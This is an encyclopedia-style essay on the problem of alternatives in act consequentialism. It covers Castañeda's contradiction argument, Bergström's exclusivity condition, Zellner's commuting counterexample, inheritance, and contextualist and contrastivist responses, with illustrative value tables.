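# The problem of alternatives and act individuation in act consequentialism

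## Act consequentialism and what it compares

Act consequentialism is the view that the moral status of an act depends on how its outcome compares with the outcomes of the other things the agent could have done instead. Its best-known form is classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the pleasure and pain they contain. The problem of alternatives is to specify which other acts belong in the comparison. The same act can be right compared with one set of alternatives and wrong compared with another, so without a specified set, the theory doesn't settle whether many ordinary acts are right or wrong. A related problem, act individuation, is to determine whether two descriptions refer to one act or two.

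Gustafsson (2024), in *Binary act consequentialism*, states the theory in three clauses:

- An act is right (permissible) if and only if its outcome is not worse than that of any alternative.
- An act ought to be done (is obligatory) if and only if its outcome is better than the outcome of every alternative.
- An act is wrong if and only if its outcome is worse than the outcome of some alternative.

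The wording "not worse than" allows for ties. If two acts tie for first place, both are permissible and neither is obligatory. Portmore, in *Consequentialism*, adds that some outcomes may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. An act whose outcome is incommensurable with that of a rival is still permissible, provided no other alternative has a better outcome.

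Most disputes among consequentialists concern the ranking of outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, an ethical egoist can accept the same general criterion as a utilitarian but rank outcomes by how good they are for the agent alone. Even a complete and correct ranking of every possible outcome would not settle which outcomes to compare. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, hold that any consequentialist needs both a theory of value and a view about which possible acts count as relevant options.

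Gustafsson illustrates the gap with a joke about whether to keep reading his paper, *Binary act consequentialism*. It is unlikely to be the best of all the papers one could be reading, so on that comparison one should probably stop. Reading it does better when compared simply with not reading it, because a reader who put it down would probably pick up something similar and no more rewarding. The two comparisons give different results even though they use the same facts and values.

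### Options, versions and outcomes

An option is an act, described at any level of detail, that the agent can perform in the situation. "Can" means that the act lies within her present voluntary control, a condition that Gustafsson (2019) adopts from G. E. Moore in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* Someone choosing today between investment banking and voluntary work has two options. If her later choices are beyond her present control, becoming a banker and giving the money away in twenty years is not a third option.

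An agent's control also limits how finely we can distinguish her options. Hájek points out in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024) that a person can decide to go to the pub, and perhaps to walk in within a particular second, but cannot decide to arrive at the seventeenth millisecond of that second rather than the eighteenth.

The problem of alternatives arises because options overlap. In *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, Portmore (2016) says that one option entails another if and only if the agent does not have the option of doing the first without doing the second. For example, baking a pumpkin pie entails baking a pie, typing the word "the" entails typing the letter "t", and both stretching now and running later entails running later. Entailment in this sense depends on what the agent can do, and logic alone need not guarantee it. In one of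 Portmore's examples, charging a phone entails using a charging cable, which holds only if the agent has no other way to charge it.

When a more specific act entails a less specific one in this way, the first is a version of the second. Walking slowly, for example, is a version of walking. The two acts are usually distinct options because the entailment runs in only one direction, so one can bake a pie without baking a pumpkin pie. But they are not alternatives, which Portmore defines as options that the agent cannot perform together. Nair defines the term in much the same way in *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*. People don't choose between baking a pie and baking a pumpkin pie as they choose between baking and going for a swim.

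The outcome of an act is everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, not only the act's effects. If she breaks a promise, the outcome includes the fact that she broke it, as well as any disappointment that follows. Gustafsson (2019) gives two ways to define the outcome exactly, as either the whole possible world that would be actual if she performed the act or the total future state of that world.

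These definitions need the word "would" because, as Hájek observes, an act nobody performs has no consequences. The agent performs only one of her options, so if the theory compared actual consequences, that option would trivially have the best ones (and also the worst). The theory must therefore compare what would happen if she performed each option. Most writers on alternatives assume that there is always a fact about this, an assumption known as counterfactual determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) lists it among the background assumptions of the literature and suggests that writers adopt it mainly for ease of exposition. These writers also assume that an agent can do things she would not in fact do. The example below relies on both assumptions.

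The debate over alternatives concerns objective obligations, which depend on all the morally relevant facts, including those the agent doesn't know. Subjective obligations depend on her beliefs, or on what her evidence supports. A doctor who in good faith prescribes a drug that will kill her patient, when a harmless one was available, violates an objective obligation and perhaps no subjective one. Restricting the debate to objective obligations means that any problems that arise can't be attributed to the agent's ignorance or miscalculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the same issues arise for subjective obligations.

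### The bag of cookies

Portmore (2016) gives the example of an agent with an unopened bag of cookies in front of her. The best thing she can do is open the bag and eat just one. But if she opened it, she would in fact eat them all and get sick, which would be worse than leaving the bag alone.

It helps to put numbers on this. The ones below are only illustrative, and nothing depends on them except their order.

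| Act | What would happen if she did it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Open the bag and eat just one | She enjoys one cookie | 3 |
| Leave the bag closed | No cookie and no sickness | 2 |
| Open the bag and eat them all | She gets sick | 1 |
| Open the bag | She eats them all and gets sick | 1 |

Opening the bag, in the last row, is something she can do, but it is not a fourth course of action alongside the other three. She can only open it in some particular way, going on to eat one cookie, all of them, or some number in between. There is still an answer to what would happen if she opened it. Nair proves a general lemma that if an agent who did A would also do B, then the outcome of A is the outcome of A-and-B. Opening the bag therefore has the same outcome as the version she would actually carry out, which need not be the outcome of the version she should carry out. Gustafsson (2014), in *Combinative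 consequentialism and the problem of act versions*, traces the whole difficulty to the fact that an act and its versions can have different consequences.

Under the criterion, opening the bag and eating just one is obligatory, because it has a better outcome than either leaving the bag closed or opening it and eating them all. Opening the bag is wrong, because it has a worse outcome than leaving it closed, and Portmore concludes that she is obligated to refrain from opening it. She thus has an obligation to open the bag and eat one and an obligation not to open the bag, and she can fulfil either but not both.

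Leaving the bag closed is no easier to classify. With a value of 2, it is better than opening the bag (1) but worse than opening the bag and eating just one (3). She could do either instead, and neither is compatible with leaving the bag closed, so requiring alternatives to exclude one another does not determine which one to compare it with.

There is a good case both for and against saying that it is permissible for her to open the bag. She ought to open it and eat one, and it would be odd to forbid her a necessary part of what she ought to do. But if she opened it, she would make herself ill. Much of the disagreement is about whether to evaluate an act by what the agent would go on to do (actualism) or by the best she could go on to do (possibilism).

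One might suspect that the example works only because of a dubious assumption about what she "would" do, and Hájek agrees that the assumption is dubious. Hájek argues that if the world is chancy, there is no truth about how an untossed coin would have landed. If the world is deterministic, a loose description such as "going to the pub" still fails to fix a single history, and small differences in timing can change which children are later conceived and so how good the whole future is. But if the act is described precisely enough to narrow the history down, it is no longer something the agent can choose to do. Hájek finds no level of detail that avoids both problems.

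This is a serious objection to the standard way of stating the theory, but it does little to remove the puzzle about the cookies. The usual fallback, which both Gustafsson (2019) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mention, is to replace the single outcome with a probability distribution over possible outcomes. Suppose that if she opened the bag there would be a chance *p* that she ate everything and a chance 1 − *p* that she stopped at one. The expected value of opening the bag is then

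1 × *p* + 3 × (1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*,

which is less than 2 whenever *p* is greater than one half. Opening the bag and eating just one still scores 3. So for anyone more likely than not to finish the bag, the two verdicts conflict exactly as before.

The other assumption, that she can stop at one, is harder to give up. If she could not stop, opening the bag and eating just one would not be an option, and the conflict would disappear. Portmore rules out this reading in a case with the same structure. A doctor can inject her patient with a proper dose of a drug, inject him with an improper dose, or not inject him. The proper dose would be best. The improper dose would kill him and send her to prison. If she did not inject him, she would lose her licence and he would be in pain for a few days until another doctor treated him. If she were to inject him, she would give the improper dose, because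 she is forming the intention to kill him. No one is coercing her, and she could give the proper dose, but she would not choose to.

In the medical case, the patient has asked for the treatment and the doctor has a contractual duty to provide it, so respect for autonomy and keeping one's commitments both favor the proper dose, as do the consequences. Portmore argues that when no other consideration opposes the consequences, any plausible moral theory will let them determine what is permissible. If that is right, Kantians and others who give outcomes only some weight face the problem too. Requiring only a good enough outcome, rather than the best one, doesn't avoid the problem, since the proper dose seems to be the doctor's only option with a good enough outcome.

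### Which acts are the same, and which to compare

These examples combine the question of whether two options are distinct with the question of whether two descriptions of what an agent did pick out the same act. Portmore's test addresses the first question, and counts two options as distinct unless each entails the other. Marrying a bachelor is therefore the same option as marrying an unmarried man, but opening the bag is a different option from opening it and eating every cookie, since the agent could do the first without the second. The test applies only to what she is able to do before she acts. If she then opens the bag and eats every cookie, it is true both that she opened the bag and that she opened it and ate every cookie, and the test does not settle whether these are two acts or a shorter and a longer description of one.

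The other question is which acts to compare, and answering the first question does not settle it. If the two reports describe one act, that act has one outcome, the sickness, but this leaves open whether leaving the bag closed must be better only than what she would do if she opened it, or also better than eating just one cookie, which she could have done. If the reports describe two acts, there are more candidates for the comparison and still no rule for choosing among them.

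Fixing which acts to compare does not settle the question of act identity either. Suppose we stipulate that the acts to compare are eating one cookie, eating them all and leaving the bag closed. "Opening the bag" is not on that list. If it is a looser name for one of the listed acts, it already has a verdict. If it is a further act, it needs its own verdict, which the stipulated comparison does not provide.

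## Castañeda's argument that utilitarianism contradicts itself

In a two-page paper, *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968), Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that act utilitarianism leads to a contradiction once we add a principle about obligation that looks very hard to deny. The argument does not depend on which outcomes are good. Critics usually object that the theory gives the wrong answers about what is right, and Feldman observed in *World Utilitarianism* (1975) that they take for granted that it has clear-cut implications. Castañeda's argument challenges that assumption. In a later chapter, also called *World utilitarianism*, Feldman (1997) warns readers against treating Castañeda's problem as a small one for specialists in deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) and calls it "deep and serious".

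### The argument step by step

Castañeda's argument concerns an act with two parts, which we can call A and B. Doing both is a version of doing A, since one can't do both without doing A, and for the same reason it is a version of doing B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the two principles that Castañeda relied on:

- If an agent ought to do both A and B, then she ought to do A and she ought to do B. In symbols, O(A & B) → O(A) & O(B). Philosophers call this the distribution of "ought" over conjunction.
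- An agent ought to do an act if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative open to her.

Distribution seems almost trivial. Cohen and Timmerman illustrate it with an invitation to an ex-partner's wedding. If you ought to accept and stay sober at the wedding, then you ought to accept, and you ought to stay sober. The utilitarian criterion is the clause about obligation from the standard statement of act consequentialism, with outcomes ranked by their balance of good over bad. Castañeda thought every existing form of utilitarianism was committed to it.

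Now suppose that doing both A and B is uniquely best. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Doing A and B has a better outcome than any alternative.
2. So the agent ought to do A and B, by the "if" half of the criterion.
3. So she ought to do A, and she ought to do B, by distribution.
4. Since she ought to do A, doing A has a better outcome than any alternative, including B, by the "only if" half of the criterion.
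5. Since she ought to do B, doing B has a better outcome than any alternative, including A, for the same reason.
6. So A has a better outcome than B, and B has a better outcome than A, which is impossible.

In Fred Westphal's (1972) example, it is a warm day and a teacher has been told to open the classroom window and shut the door before the first class. Opening the window would let in air and shutting the door would keep out hallway noise, and both would help the students learn. The values below are illustrative.

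| What the teacher does | Value |
|---|---|
| Opens the window and shuts the door | 5 |
| Opens the window and leaves the door open | 3 |
| Leaves the window closed and shuts the door | 2 |
| Leaves the window closed and the door open | 0 |

The teacher ought to do both, so by distribution he ought to open the window and he ought to shut the door. If these acts are alternatives to each other, each must have a better outcome than the other. But if the teacher would do both acts if he did either, the two acts have the same outcome, with a value of 5. Under the criterion, neither is then obligatory, although by distribution both are.

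### Dropping "only if"

Castañeda blamed the "only if" half of the criterion and proposed to remove it. Under the revised criterion, an agent ought to do an act *if* it would bring about more good than any alternative. The teacher still ought to open the window and shut the door, and by distribution he ought to do each. But we can no longer infer from "he ought to open the window" that opening it would bring about more good than shutting the door, so the argument stops at step 3.

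This works, but it leaves a much weaker theory. The weakened principle gives a sufficient condition for obligation but not a necessary one, so by itself it can never show that an act is *not* obligatory. If two acts tie for best, the original criterion implies that neither is obligatory and that no worse act is obligatory either. The weakened principle implies nothing in this case, and is even consistent with an obligation to do a third act with a terrible outcome. Castañeda accepted that something was missing and thought it an open question whether utilitarianism could supply necessary conditions for obligation.

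### Bergström's reply

The philosopher Lars Bergström, who wrote the most influential replies to Castañeda, objected to the words "including B" in the derivation above. The criterion requires an obligatory act to have better consequences than its alternatives, and B is not an alternative to A. By hypothesis the agent ought to do both, so she must be able to do both, and acts that she can do together are not alternatives. Bergström had already held in a 1966 book, two years before Castañeda's paper, that acts are alternatives in the morally relevant sense only if they are "incompatible or mutually exclusive".

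Gustafsson defends the condition with a variation on one of Bergström's own arguments. Act consequentialism is supposed to guide choices between acts, and someone who can do two things together doesn't have to choose between them. Gustafsson allows one exception, when we describe the acts as doing only the first and doing only the second. The teacher does face a choice between opening *only* the window and shutting *only* the door, which may be why it sounds natural to ask which of the two is better. But distribution implies that he ought to open the window, not that he ought to open only the window, and he can open it while also shutting the door.

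Bergström's condition removes the contradiction in the classroom example. The alternatives to opening the window all involve leaving it closed, and the best of them has a value of 2. Opening the window has a value of 5 if the teacher would also shut the door, so it is obligatory. The alternatives to shutting the door all involve leaving it open, and the best of them has a value of 3, so shutting the door is obligatory too. Doing both is also obligatory, because it is better than every act that excludes it. All three acts are therefore obligatory, as distribution requires, and no act has to be better than itself or better than an act that is better than it.

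The same reply works against a variant of the argument that treats the whole act as an alternative to its parts. If opening the window were an alternative to opening the window and shutting the door, each would have to have better consequences than the other. But one can't do both things without opening the window, so these aren't alternatives either.

Castañeda and Bergström continued their exchange into the 1970s. Much of it concerned which alternatives are morally relevant, since requiring alternatives to be mutually exclusive still leaves many sets of acts to choose from. Bergström also tried further formulations of utilitarianism that would avoid Castañeda's objection.

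### Dating the acts

Dag Prawitz (1970) and Westphal instead proposed separating A and B by attaching a time to each act. Suppose the teacher would open the window at 9:00 and shut the door at 9:01. We compare opening the window at 9:00 only with other things he could do at 9:00, and shutting the door at 9:01 only with other things he could do at 9:01. We compare the joint act with the other courses of action that would fill both minutes. We never compare opening the window with shutting the door, so neither has to be better than the other. Westphal claimed that each act is then uniquely best at its own time, and that the pair is uniquely best over the whole period.

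One drawback is that the parts of an act can happen at the same time. Someone who ought to sing while playing the piano ought to sing and ought to play, and dating the two acts doesn't separate them. Bergström's condition does, since singing doesn't exclude playing.

A more serious drawback is that the proposal works only if every part of the best sequence is also the best thing to do when its time comes. This is true in the classroom example, because fresh air is worth having even with a noisy hallway, and quiet is worth having even in a stuffy room. Harold Zellner (1972) described a case in which it is false.

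### Zellner's counterexample

Tom can commute to campus and teach his classes, which would be best. He can also stay away and lend his car to two people for a date, which would be second best. Or he can commute to campus and skip his classes, which would be worst. But if he commuted to campus, he would skip his classes.

When Tom must decide whether to set off, commuting would lead to the worst of the three outcomes, because he would not go on to teach. Lending the car would turn out better. So commuting is not the best thing he can do at that time, even though it is a necessary part of the best thing he can do overall. The criterion therefore implies that he ought to commute and teach, but also that it is not the case that he ought to commute. By distribution, the first claim implies that he ought to commute, which contradicts the second. Specifying when each act occurs makes no difference,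 because the comparison is already between commuting and lending the car, either of which he could do at that time.

Dayton (1979), in *Course of Action Utilitarianism*, traces the whole discussion to the fact that how much good an act does often depends on the larger course of action it belongs to. Dayton concludes that act utilitarianism is at best incomplete without an account of whole courses of action. Zellner's case supports this, since commuting does some good as part of a teaching day and none as part of a day spent skipping class.

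Prawitz and Westphal also defended the principle that an act is permissible if and only if it is part of a set of acts that would bring about the most good of any set the agent could perform. Commuting is part of the best set, so Tom may commute. Cohen and Timmerman count this as one of the earliest defences of possibilism, though neither Prawitz nor Westphal used the name. The principle avoids the contradiction because whether Tom may commute now depends on whether he could go on to teach, not on what would happen if he commuted. Anyone who holds that an act's own outcome settles whether it is permissible would have to give up that view to accept this solution.

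Castañeda's remedy also works less well here than in the classroom example. If we drop "only if" from the clause about obligation, we can no longer conclude that commuting isn't obligatory, which removes that contradiction. But commuting has a worse outcome than lending the car, and Tom can't do both. Commuting would therefore still be wrong under act consequentialism's clause about wrongness, and obligatory by distribution. To avoid this, we would have to weaken the clause about wrongness as well, and the theory would then no longer imply that an act is wrong simply because something better was available.

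### Inheritance

Zellner concluded that we should reject the utilitarian criterion, because it conflicts with a basic principle of inference. The principle is inheritance: if an agent ought to do one act, and doing it entails doing another, then she ought to do the other act too. Standard deontic logic contains a formal version:

If ⊢ A → B, then ⊢ O(A) → O(B).

The symbol ⊢ means that logic alone is enough to prove what follows it. Nair formulates inheritance in terms of abilities instead. If an agent ought to do A, can do B, and cannot do A without doing B, then she ought to do B. This version covers more cases. For example, it implies that someone who ought to charge her phone, and can only do so with a cable, ought to use the cable.

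Cohen and Timmerman point out that inheritance implies distribution, because doing A and B entails doing A and entails doing B. Distribution, which is Castañeda's principle, also implies inheritance if, like Portmore, we count two options as the same when each entails the other. Suppose the agent can't do A without doing B. Then doing A entails doing A and B, and doing A and B entails doing A, so these are one option. If she ought to do A, she therefore ought to do A and B, and by distribution she ought to do B.

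Inheritance conflicts with the criterion in Zellner's case. Commuting and teaching has a better outcome than anything incompatible with it, so under the criterion Tom ought to do it. He can't do it without commuting, so by inheritance he ought to commute. But lending the car is incompatible with commuting and has a better outcome, so under the criterion it is not the case that he ought to commute. Every comparison in this argument is between acts that Tom can't do together.

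A similar argument works for permissibility. Portmore assumes that an act is permissible if and only if it is optimal, at least when no other moral consideration opposes the consequences, and that if an act is permissible, so is any option it entails. These assumptions lead to a contradiction if an optimal act entails a suboptimal one. The entailed act is then permissible because the optimal act is, and impermissible because it is suboptimal. This version doesn't require a single best act, so it still applies when several acts tie for first place. Portmore compares each option with every other option, including compatible ones, but the argument still works under Bergström's condition in Zellner's case, where commuting is worse than something that excludes it.

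The main argument for inheritance is that we rely on it whenever we reason from ends to means. Portmore gives the example of someone who has promised to bring a home-made pumpkin pie to a family Thanksgiving. She can't keep the promise without baking a pie, so it seems to follow that she is permitted to bake one, and that she ought to. If inheritance were false, this inference would be invalid, and we would need another explanation of why it seems good.

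Gustafsson rejects inheritance, at least for consequentialists who value an act by what would actually happen if the agent did it. By that measure, commuting leads to the worst outcome Tom could bring about, and it is hard to see why a consequentialist should accept that Tom ought to commute merely because commuting is part of something better he could do.

Defenders of inheritance can point out that an obligation to commute is not an obligation to commute in any way one likes. Portmore notes that if you may kiss your partner passionately, it follows that you may kiss her, but not that you may kiss her in some other way. Similarly, Tom's obligation to commute wouldn't make it permissible to commute and skip class, which would still be wrong. This answers the charge that inheritance permits the worst outcome. It doesn't fully answer Gustafsson, because Tom would in fact skip class if he commuted,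 and this matters to any theory that judges commuting by its outcome. Nair thinks inheritance is plausible, though controversial, and counts it against a theory if the theory has to reject the principle.

### How much of the contradiction survives

We can say exactly when Bergström's reply succeeds. Let *v*(A) be the value of what would happen if the agent did A, and suppose that doing both A and B is better than any act incompatible with doing both. Any act C that excludes A also excludes doing both A and B, so *v*(A & B) > *v*(C).

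Suppose the agent would also do B if she did A. Then *v*(A) = *v*(A & B), so A has a higher value than every act that excludes it, and the criterion makes A obligatory, just as distribution does. This is the case of the teacher who would follow both instructions, and here Bergström's reply removes the contradiction completely.

If the agent would do A without B, whether A is obligatory depends on how bad that would be. Suppose the teacher would open the window but leave the door open. Opening the window then has a value of 3, less than the 5 he could achieve by also shutting the door. But the best act that leaves the window closed has a value of only 2, so opening the window is still obligatory, and there is again no contradiction. If we had counted compatible acts as alternatives, there would have been a contradiction, because opening the window would have had a lower value than opening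 the window and shutting the door.

The contradiction remains when the agent would do A without B, and some act C that excludes A is at least as good as what would then happen, so that *v*(C) ≥ *v*(A). This is true in Tom's case, and in the case of someone who would finish a bag of cookies once she opened it. Requiring alternatives to exclude one another doesn't remove the contradiction, because lending the car already excludes commuting, and leaving the bag closed already excludes opening it.

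Even here, Castañeda's conclusion that utilitarianism is formally incoherent is too strong. With alternatives restricted to incompatible acts, the criterion is consistent on its own, since it never requires each of two acts to be better than the other. The contradiction appears only when we add distribution or inheritance. A utilitarian can therefore avoid it by rejecting both principles and accepting that Tom ought to commute and teach although it is not the case that he ought to commute. This position is uncomfortable because commuting is wrong under the clause about wrongness, so Tom can't do what he ought to do without doing something wrong by the same theory.

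## Bergström's question of which alternatives are relevant

The trouble over Tom's commute came from comparing each act with every act that excludes it. In *The Alternatives and Consequences of Actions* (1966), Bergström instead sorted an agent's options into sets and compared each act only with the other members of its set. An act is then right, wrong or obligatory relative to a set, and the theory needs an account of which sets are relevant.

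### Two conditions on a set of alternatives

Bergström built his sets from the acts, including refraining, that one person can perform at one moment. A set of such acts is an alternative-set only if the acts are jointly exhaustive, so that the agent can't avoid doing at least one of them, and mutually exclusive, so that she can't do more than one.

As Gustafsson reports it, the argument for exhaustiveness is that if the agent could avoid every act in the set, the outcome of avoiding them all would seem to matter too. An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* shows what goes wrong without the condition. Someone can get to work by bicycle, bus or SUV. Cycling is best, because it pollutes least and gives her some exercise, and driving is worst. If we compare only the bus and the SUV, she ought to take the bus, but taking the bus is wrong once we include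 the bicycle.

We can make any set of alternatives exhaustive by adding "do none of these", but the set may still not list the best act separately. Suppose we list the bus, the SUV and "neither". Cycling and staying in bed both fall under "neither". If she would stay in bed if she took neither, then "neither" has the outcome of staying in bed, and the bus may again come out best even though cycling is better.

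The earlier argument for exclusivity was that an agent doesn't have to choose between two acts if she can do both. Bergström gave another argument, but according to Gustafsson it relied on inheritance, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that principle.

Together the conditions ensure that, whatever the agent does, she performs exactly one act in the set. If the set is finite and we can rank all the outcomes, at least one act is optimal, so relative to any single set there is something she may do.

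An option and its versions aren't alternatives to each other, so they belong to different alternative-sets, and there are many such sets. If an agent has only three fully specific courses of action open to her, and any grouping of them counts as an option, she has four alternative-sets with two or more members. With five courses of action, she has 51.

### Walking and talking

Gustafsson illustrates the resulting problem with a walk. The agent can walk and talk, walk in silence, or not walk. If she walked, she would be silent, so walking has the same value as walking in silence. The values below are illustrative.

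| Option | Value | Relative to {walk, not walk} | Relative to {walk and talk, walk in silence, not walk} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and talk | 3 | Not in the set | Obligatory |
| Not walk | 2 | Obligatory | Wrong |
| Walk in silence | 1 | Not in the set | Wrong |
| Walk | 1 | Wrong | Not in the set |

Both sets meet Bergström's two conditions. She must either walk or not walk, and can't do both. If she walks, she must either talk or be silent, and can't do both. Not walking has a value of 2. It is obligatory relative to the two-member set, where walking has a value of 1, but wrong relative to the three-member set, where walking and talking has a value of 3. If both sets are relevant, the same act is both obligatory and wrong.

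Exclusivity removed the clash that Castañeda found, in which each of two compatible acts had to be better than the other. It doesn't remove this one, because neither set contains compatible acts. Giving up inheritance or distribution, which resolved Zellner's case, doesn't help either, because the derivation uses neither principle. It relies only on the consequentialist criterion and the assumption that both sets are relevant.

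The two sets lead to conflicting verdicts in this way only when not walking is better than the walk she would take but worse than the best walk she could take. If she would talk on her walk, walking would have a value of 3, and not walking would be wrong relative to both sets. If not walking had a value of 4, it would be obligatory relative to both.

The problem can arise without weakness of will. In *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Tännsjö credits Bergström with noticing the paradox and gives an example. You can invite a friend to dinner by phone or by card, or not invite him. He loves getting cards, and a phone call would turn out worse than no invitation. Suppose that if you invited him, you would phone, perhaps because you don't know he loves cards. Then you ought not to invite him if the alternatives are just inviting him and not inviting him, but you ought to send him a card if phoning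 and sending a card count as separate alternatives.

If we value walking by the best walk she could take, the choice of set no longer matters. Walking then has a value of 3 rather than 1, and not walking is wrong relative to both sets. Gustafsson shows that, under possibilism, any act that is right relative to one alternative-set is right relative to every other set it belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats the question of which alternatives are relevant as the crux of the dispute between actualists and possibilists. Anyone who values an act by what would actually happen still needs a way to choose between the sets.

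### The search for a criterion

The standard response, according to *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions*, is to apply act consequentialism only to certain relevant alternative-sets. Bergström took this approach himself and spent years trying to make it work.

In the 1966 book, Bergström considered the simplest rule, which counts as relevant only sets consisting of an act and its omission. He found it "entirely arbitrary" to exclude more detailed sets, and he objected that the rule doesn't settle which of the many two-member sets an agent should use. He concluded that a further criterion was needed. In *Myślenie teleologiczne w moralności*, an early Polish review of the book, Jacek Hołówka observed that Bergström did not find one.

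Hołówka thought Bergström had created the difficulty by grouping acts by time. If the alternatives are all the things a person could do at a given moment, they include acts that have nothing in common except that she could do them now. Hołówka proposed grouping acts by the moral problem they respond to. Time would matter only where it is part of the problem, as when a doctor must choose between a scheduled operation and the victim of a street accident. We could then survey all the available courses of action together, without first deciding which set of alternatives is the most important.

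This is a reasonable complaint about how people deliberate, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about the walk. Both sets in that case are about what to do about the walk, and they differ only in detail. If we survey their members together, we get a list that includes both "walk" and "walk and talk", which aren't alternatives to each other.

In 1968 Bergström proposed a recursive formulation of utilitarianism, which defines the status of some acts in terms of the status of others. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Lars Bergström* page, he intended it to satisfy the principle that "ought" distributes over conjunction. Castañeda criticized it, and in 1973 Bergström replied that the criticisms were inconclusive. Even if he was right, a recursive definition has to start with some acts whose status doesn't depend on that of others, and we would still need a reason to start with those acts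 rather than with more or less detailed ones.

He criticized the two-member sets further in 1971. By 1976 he was also questioning inheritance, which he had relied on ten years earlier, for much the same reason that Gustafsson gives for rejecting it. Abandoning inheritance would remove one way of testing a proposed criterion. In 1966 Bergström could object to a choice of sets because it made a specific act obligatory and the less specific act it entails wrong. Without inheritance, that combination is no longer clearly a defect.

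Twenty years later there was still no criterion for which alternatives are relevant. In *Reflections on Consequentialism*, Bergström (1996) discussed decision rules that apply to a table of alternatives, possible circumstances and outcomes. He called determining the relevant table "a major problem" and said that decision theory offers little help. His solution was to qualify every such rule so that it holds only other things being equal, and only when the table is morally relevant. This qualification states what a rule needs, but it leaves "morally relevant" unexplained.

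An example from the same paper shows how much depends on the level of detail. Bergström is about to go to the cinema when he realizes that he could spend the money on a lottery ticket, win a million dollars and give it to Oxfam. Ten thousand tickets are unsold, buyers can ask for any number, and the winning ticket is number 4711. He doesn't know this, but he could ask for that ticket, and if he did he would get it. According to objective consequentialism, he therefore ought to buy it, and going to the cinema is wrong.

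Bergström used the example to argue against objective consequentialism, because he thought a moral requirement must rest on some feature of an act that the agent could have good reason to believe it has. The example also has the same structure as the walk. If the agent bought a ticket without knowing which one wins, he would almost certainly pick a loser. So if the options are going to the cinema, buying a ticket and doing neither, going to the cinema may well be best. But if buying each numbered ticket counts as a separate option, going to the cinema is wrong, because buying the winning ticket is better. One could reject the finer division because the agent has no way of picking out the winning ticket, but this makes the relevant set of alternatives depend on what he knows, whereas objective obligations are supposed to depend on all the facts.

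We face a similar choice between arbitrariness and circularity with any criterion. We might say that the relevant options are the ones the agent has in mind. The walker could then make staying at home right by never thinking of talking, which seems too easy. Or we might say that the relevant set is the one that draws all the morally relevant distinctions. If a distinction is morally relevant when it affects which acts are right, this criterion is circular, because we wanted the set to find out which acts are right.

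A consequentialist can avoid the circle by saying that a distinction is relevant when it affects the value of the outcome. Talking and being silent then count as different options, since one has a value of 3 and the other a value of 1. But almost any further detail about the walk could also affect the value of the outcome, so this criterion leads towards including only the most specific acts the agent can perform. Whether alternatives should be that specific is a substantive question. An actualist may think that whether the agent should walk depends on the fact that she would be silent, and that a conversation she could have but wouldn't have is irrelevant.

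Tännsjö reports that few philosophers share Bergström's way of picking out the relevant set, and that there are very many rival proposals. He gives up the search for the right one and applies the utilitarian criterion only to particular acts that someone performs, which in his view have no versions. His proposal depends on what makes an act the particular act it is.

### Letting the context decide

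Some consequentialists deny that any set of alternatives is privileged. Norcross (1997), in *Good and bad actions*, argued that consequentialism can't give a satisfactory account of the goodness of actions, at least on the most natural approach, and can't strictly rank actions performed by different people or at different times. He later defended contextualism, on which an act is right if and only if it is at least as good as the appropriate alternative, and the conversational context determines which alternative is appropriate.

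Norcross's main example is about good acts, though he treats right acts in the same way. Ten people are trapped in a burning building. A rescuer can bring them out one at a time, at some risk and with great effort. She saves nine and then stops, exhausted and burned, although she could have saved the tenth. It seems wrong to deny that her act was good, but also wrong to call it good without qualification, since she left someone behind. Norcross answers that saving nine is good compared with saving eight or fewer, but not good compared with saving ten. Someone who calls her act good in ordinary conversation is usually making the first comparison.

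The same treatment works for the walk. "She ought to stay at home" can be true in a conversation about whether she should go out, and false in a conversation about whether she should go out and talk to someone. This is no more contradictory than calling a child tall for her age and short compared with adults.

It is difficult to explain how a context picks out the appropriate alternative, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that nobody has managed it. He goes through the likely answers. The speaker, the audience and the agent may all be in different contexts, as when people listen on Wednesday to a recording made on Tuesday about something that happened on Monday. If the appropriate alternative is whatever the participants are attending to, a defense lawyer can make his client's act a good one by pointing out that the client killed three people when he could have killed five. If it is what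 people normally do, laziness among firefighters lowers the standard for all of them. And if it is what the agent morally ought to have considered, the account is circular, because it was supposed to explain moral judgments.

Norcross accepts that there may be no simple rule, and distinguishes the appropriate alternative from the merely salient one. This distinction blocks the lawyer's trick, but it needs an account of appropriateness. Contextualism explains why both verdicts on the walk can seem true, but not how to work out which one is true on a given occasion, which was Bergström's problem. Two of the criteria that failed to solve that problem also fail here, for much the same reasons. If attention determines the appropriate alternative, the verdict is too easy to change, and if moral norms determine it, the account is circular.

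### Judging acts only relative to a stated set

Sinnott-Armstrong instead proposes contrastivism, which drops the appeal to context. On this view, the basic moral facts all have the form "she ought to do this rather than that", and each depends only on how the stated acts compare. Contrastivists accept the common view that what someone ought to do depends on what she can do, but add that it also varies with the comparison, even when her options stay the same. On the same morning, with all three vehicles available, the commuter ought to take the bus rather than drive, but ought not to take the bus rather than cycle.

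Contrastivists keep Bergström's exclusivity condition but give up exhaustiveness, since a comparison between the bus and the SUV leaves out the bicycle. They can also explain why inheritance seems to fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to a puzzle devised by Alf Ross. If you ought to mail a letter, and mailing it entails mailing it or burning it, then by inheritance you ought to mail it or burn it, which sounds absurd. But "mail it" and "mail it or burn it" aren't mutually exclusive, so they can't belong to the same set, and the inference moves from one set of alternatives to another. Similarly, the agent ought to walk and talk relative to the three-member set, but it doesn't follow that she ought to walk relative to the two-member set.

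A standard objection to contrastivism is that it can make almost anything obligatory if the alternative is bad enough. For example, it implies that you ought to burn down your neighbor's house while she is at work rather than burn it down with her inside. Most contrastivists reply that this claim is true, but that in ordinary life those are never the only relevant alternatives, since you could also bring her cookies or watch television.

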